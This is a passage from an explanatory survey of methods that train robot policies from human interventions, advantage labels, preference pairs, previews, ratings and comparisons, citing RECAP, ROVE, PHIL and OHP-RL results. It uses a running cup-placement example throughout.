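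The bonus still can't show that A is better than C. When the operator stops D and does B, B gets the bonus, which puts it further above D but can also put it above A. Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that this bias disappears because interventions become rarer, so steps with a bonus make up a shrinking share of the data. That works for actions the robot also takes itself, since the robot's own examples carry no bonus and lower the average. But if only the operator does B in a certain situation, every example of B there includes the bonus, however rare such examples are.

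### Scoring actions by how much time they save

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence score the robot's own actions with a method called RECAP, described in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*. The reward is −1 for every step, 0 for finishing successfully and a large penalty for failing. They train a network to predict the total remaining reward from camera images and the instruction. For an attempt that is going well, the prediction is roughly minus the number of steps left.

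The *advantage* of an action measures how much better things went than this prediction. Over a stretch of N steps it is

advantage = rewards during the stretch + value at the end − value at the start

Calculating the advantage doesn't require anyone to intervene. Suppose the network predicts 200 more steps, so the value is −200. If it predicts 130 more after the robot has taken 50, the advantage is −50 − 130 + 200 = 20, meaning that the robot saved 20 steps. If it predicts 170 more instead, the advantage is −20, meaning that the robot lost 20 steps.

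RECAP turns these scores into labels. An action whose advantage exceeds a threshold set for the task gets the text "Advantage: positive", and any other action gets "Advantage: negative". The policy trains on all of the actions, with the label as part of its input, so it can learn from poor attempts too. When the robot is working, engineers give the policy the positive label so that it produces the kind of action that had that label in training, rather than copying the poor attempts.

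A label with two possible values may seem no better than silence. The important difference is that the standard rises with the robot's performance. Suppose a value network could predict the operator's values for the cup, and a placement counted as positive if it was better than the average of the latest attempts. Starting from the mediocre policy used before, the robot would improve like this:

| Round | Average value before training | Positive placements | Robot's behavior after training |
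|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | A, B, C | 8% A, 25% B, 67% C |
| 2 | 6.8 | A, B | 25% A, 75% B |
| 3 | 8.5 | A | 100% A |

The first round has the same result as copying the attempts nobody stopped. A robot that only copied those attempts would stay at that result, but this one goes on to drop C and then B. In practice, dropping them would take longer, because RECAP keeps all the earlier attempts, which hold the average down. Engineers can counteract this by setting the threshold higher.

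The values in this example are the operator's, whereas those in RECAP depend only on success and time. RECAP can therefore rank two placements that she lets pass, but it ranks the faster one higher, so the robot learns to do C if C is faster.

### What RECAP achieved

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on making espresso, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes. Adding data from the robot's own work more than doubled successes per hour for espresso and for a varied pile of laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Some of the drop in failures reflects faster work, since each task had a time limit and most of the failed boxes were ones the robot didn't finish in time.

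Their experiment with T-shirts and shorts is the most relevant here because it used no interventions. Robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds. The first round raised the success rate above 90%, and the second mainly made the robot faster. Successes per hour rose by 50% overall. The second round is good evidence that a robot can keep improving, at least in speed, among behaviors that all count as successful.

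Amin and colleagues doubt that corrections alone could have done this. They think that taking over disrupts the robot's work, and that even experts can't improve subtle qualities such as overall speed this way. They use corrections to fix large mistakes and leave the details to the robot's own practice. The training method also matters. With the same data, an older method that gives more weight to high-advantage actions reached a reasonable success rate but produced a much slower robot.

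RECAP still relies on people to judge every attempt on several measures of quality, and the researchers combine these judgments into a single label for success or failure. The separate judgments might show which of two successful folds was neater, but combining them discards that information.

### Corrections of mixed quality

RECAP labels every correction positive, which is risky when the operator has trouble controlling the robot. In *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics, one person watches a humanoid robot with dexterous hands for trouble and decides when to take over. Another, wearing a headset and motion-capture equipment, must then match the robot's pose before moving it. Even skilled operators hesitate, pull the hand back or need time to adjust.

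The method divides an attempt with an intervention into the robot's own part, an adaptation stage and a recovery stage. As in RECAP, each step has a reward of −1 and success has a reward of 0. Failure and the end of the adaptation stage each carry a penalty of 500. If the recovery takes 100 steps, the situation at its start has a value of about −100, while the situation just before the adaptation stage ends has a value of about −600. An action that takes the robot from normal operation into such a low-value situation gets a very low score, and the operator's fumbling doesn't count as part of a good recovery.

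ROVE also uses an optimistic value estimate. Suppose half of the recordings from some situation finish in 100 steps and the other half take 300. An ordinary estimate would be the average, −200. ROVE gives underestimates more weight than overestimates, and if they count nine times as much, the estimate becomes −120. The robot then has to do nearly as well as the better recordings to earn a positive label, whether a person or the policy was in control.

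Over three rounds, ROVE's success rate rose from 45% to 80% for erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% for putting bread in a toaster. HG-DAgger, which imitates the corrections, did worse on both tasks than a policy trained only on demonstrations, and its robot often hesitated. ROVE also had a higher average success rate than RECAP. These results show that scoring corrections can work better than assuming they are good. They don't show whether the successful attempts became faster or gentler.

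The score's accuracy depends on the network that produces it. An early version of ROVE's critic scored a partly erased board too highly, though an operator could have seen at a glance that the job was unfinished. Adding videos of people doing the task corrected this in the example that *ROVE* presents.

### Preferences from interventions

A third group of methods turns interventions into preferences. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, show the operator of a simulated car where it will go during the next second, and she takes over if she expects trouble. Each takeover then yields a pair: her action a⁺ and the robot's action a⁻, which she didn't allow. Training minimizes

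−log σ(β [log π(a⁺ | s) − log π(a⁻ | s)])

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), π is the policy and β is a constant. This loss shrinks as her action becomes more probable relative to the robot's. The method also imitates her actions directly.

Cai and colleagues copy each pair to the next few situations on the car's predicted path, assuming the operator would have made the same correction there. This teaches the car about dangerous places it never reached. But the further ahead the copies go, the less likely the assumption is to hold. Copying to four situations worked best in the driving task.

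After a person supervised 10,000 steps, which took 12 minutes, the car completed 76% of its test drives. The best of the other methods completed 46%, EIL only 1%, and the person 95%. The person was in control for 29% of the steps, compared with 32% to 69% for the other methods that used interventions. The researchers tested their method only in simulation.

Mo and colleagues also pair the operator's action with the robot action it replaced, but combine the pairs with a success reward. The weight of a pair depends on

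σ(Q(s, operator's action) − Q(s, robot's current action))

The critic that supplies Q learns from the success reward, so if the robot has since found a better action than the operator's, the pair loses weight. Where the operator stays silent, training pushes the weight toward zero, so the method treats silence as tolerance rather than as a preference.

The weight can't fall far, however. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the two values can't differ by much more than 1, so the weight stays between about 0.27 and 0.73. An operator's action therefore still influences the policy even when the critic scores it far below the robot's.

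| Method | Bell | Ball | Sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |

The success rates in the table come from robots working without supervision. OHP-RL needed the task reward as well as the operator's interventions, since its success rate on the bell fell to 34% without the reward. The operator had intervened when the arm strayed toward unsafe positions, so the robot learned to approach the bell from above. Her interventions supplied a requirement that the reward lacked, but it was one she was already enforcing.

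### Preferences from previews

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) bring the preview to real robots in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*. The operator wears a headset that shows the gripper's predicted motion for the next 1.5 seconds, overlaid on the room in front of her. While she controls the robot, the policy keeps predicting what it would do. The method, called PHIL, pairs each prediction with the movement the robot actually made from the same position. When she likes a prediction, she lets go and the robot continues by itself.

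With five correction episodes per condition, PHIL succeeded in 70.3% of attempts on average, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger. For a policy built on a large pretrained model, the figures were 76.9% and 57.8%. But only PHIL learned from corrections made with the preview. Jiang and colleagues also tested the other combinations of method and preview with little initial training data. The table gives averages over their four tasks, with 25 attempts at each.

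| How the operator made the corrections | HG-DAgger | PHIL |
|---|---|---|
| Without preview | 37% | 31% |
| With preview | 40% | 54% |
| Some of each | 52% | 12% |

PHIL had an advantage only when all the corrections came from previews. HG-DAgger trained on a mixture of corrections did nearly as well as PHIL at its best, but PHIL did very badly when trained on the same mixture. Each row is based on only five recorded episodes per task, so another set of recordings might give different results.

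The researchers also counted unnecessary recovery movements, such as a robot backing off when nothing had gone wrong. They counted these only in successful attempts, so this is one of the few measures here of quality beyond success. Training on corrections made with the preview reduced these movements about tenfold. HG-DAgger's robots also made fewer of them, so the benefit came from keeping recoveries out of the training data, not from ranking successful attempts.

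### Which actions do the pairs compare?

All three methods put the operator's behavior on one side of the pair and rejected robot behavior on the other.

| Method | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive Preference Learning | operator's action | robot's action at the takeover, copied to predicted situations |
| OHP-RL | operator's action | robot's action at the same step |
| PHIL | the 30 actions carried out | the robot's 30 predicted actions while the operator was in control |

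In the cup example, the pairs are B over D and B over E. Each pair has an acceptable behavior on one side of the tolerance threshold and an unacceptable one on the other. A and C never appear in a pair because the operator never stops them. Even a million such pairs would not show whether the operator prefers A or C.

PHIL can pair two acceptable behaviors by accident. It treats every prediction the robot makes while the operator stays in control as rejected, except the last one before she lets go. But she might keep control just to finish a movement. If she has stopped D and is doing B when the robot predicts a switch to A, PHIL records that she prefers B to A, although nobody asked her to compare them.

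OHP-RL's weighting formula uses the critic to compare the operator's B with whatever the robot would do now, which may be A or C. The comparison therefore depends on the success reward, not on the operator's preference.

Previews make an operator's silence easier to interpret. If she sees the robot's next second of motion before it happens and does nothing, there is less doubt about what she was judging, though she may still have found the motion merely tolerable.

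### Asking for praise and ratings

The most direct way to find out what an operator thinks of A and C is to ask her. In *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, Baraka, Idrees and colleagues compare the signals people use to teach robots. They consider evaluations simple to give but subjective, often too vague and sometimes inconsistent. Two people may judge the same action differently, and one person's judgments may vary with their attention.

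Adding just one button, for praise, can separate some of the behaviors that the operator lets pass. Suppose she praises A and B nine times out of ten and never praises C. Silence is then ten times as likely after C as after A or B, so it becomes evidence against C. Praise adds a second threshold above the one for letting a behavior pass, but it doesn't distinguish A from B.

This works only if the learner knows how the operator uses the button. In the dog-training experiments, most people rewarded good behavior when they could, so asking for praise may feel more natural than asking for silence. But in the Pac-Man experiment, viewers who had to save "correct" for the best moves gave less useful judgments than before.

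Ratings allow finer distinctions, since an operator could give A five points, B four and C three. If she is watching anyway, rating each attempt takes her a few seconds. Rating from recordings takes much longer. RECAP's 300 attempts per round at folding T-shirts and shorts could each last up to 200 seconds, so watching them all at normal speed could take nearly 17 hours. Points also mean different things to different people, and four points in the first hour may not mean the same as four points in the third.

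### Comparing two recordings

Comparisons avoid the problem of deciding what a point on a rating scale means. The operator watches two attempts that she let pass and says which was better. Her silence couldn't show this because she stayed silent during both.

A comparison between two recordings can be very informative when one is much better than the other. Suppose recording A is either better than recording C by 4 or worse by 4. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, one answer in favor of A multiplies by about 55 the odds that A is better. If the difference is only 0.5, the operator picks the better recording 62% of the time, and her answer multiplies the odds by 1.6. Baraka and colleagues also warn that rankings may be less informative when the options are similar.

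They also warn that rankings take time and work poorly when people care about several things at once. If ranking 100 recordings took 500 comparisons and each recording lasted 30 seconds, the operator would spend more than eight hours watching. But a robot may not need a complete ranking, because a few answers can supply the information a reward is missing. In the table with seconds and bumps, if the operator prefers A to C, avoiding a bump is worth more than two seconds to her. If she also prefers B to C, avoiding a bump is worth more than three seconds. Those two answers are enough to put the cup behaviors in the right order.

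Cai and colleagues get pairs from interventions rather than preference labels, which they describe as burdensome and noisy. Their pairs take less extra work because the operator has to intervene anyway, but they measure something different from preference labels. Baraka and colleagues describe the burdens of ratings and rankings without measuring them, so their account doesn't settle how much operator time a better robot justifies.

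### Raising the standard

An operator who becomes stricter as the robot improves also distinguishes between behaviors she used to let pass, but she must intervene more often at a time when the robot hardly needs it. If the cup robot does A in 5% of attempts, B in 55% and C in 40%, an operator who starts stopping C goes from no interventions to eight in every 20 attempts.

She can avoid these takeovers by letting the robot finish and marking the result as a failure afterward. Amin and colleagues tried this with a single T-shirt, which the robot had to fold with the collar centered and facing up. They laid the shirt out in a way that often made the earlier policy fail. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot met the strict standard 97% of the time and worked fast, without any interventions or new demonstrations. However, someone had to judge the results, and the method suits only mistakes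 that are harmless to complete, such as folding a shirt badly. It doesn't suit mistakes such as bumping a plate, which could break.

Once the standard changes, the earlier recordings contain many attempts at C that the operator let pass, while the new ones contain attempts that she stopped. EIL would treat her like an inconsistent operator and put C exactly on the threshold. So engineers need to record which standard applied to each attempt and relabel or discard her earlier silence about C.
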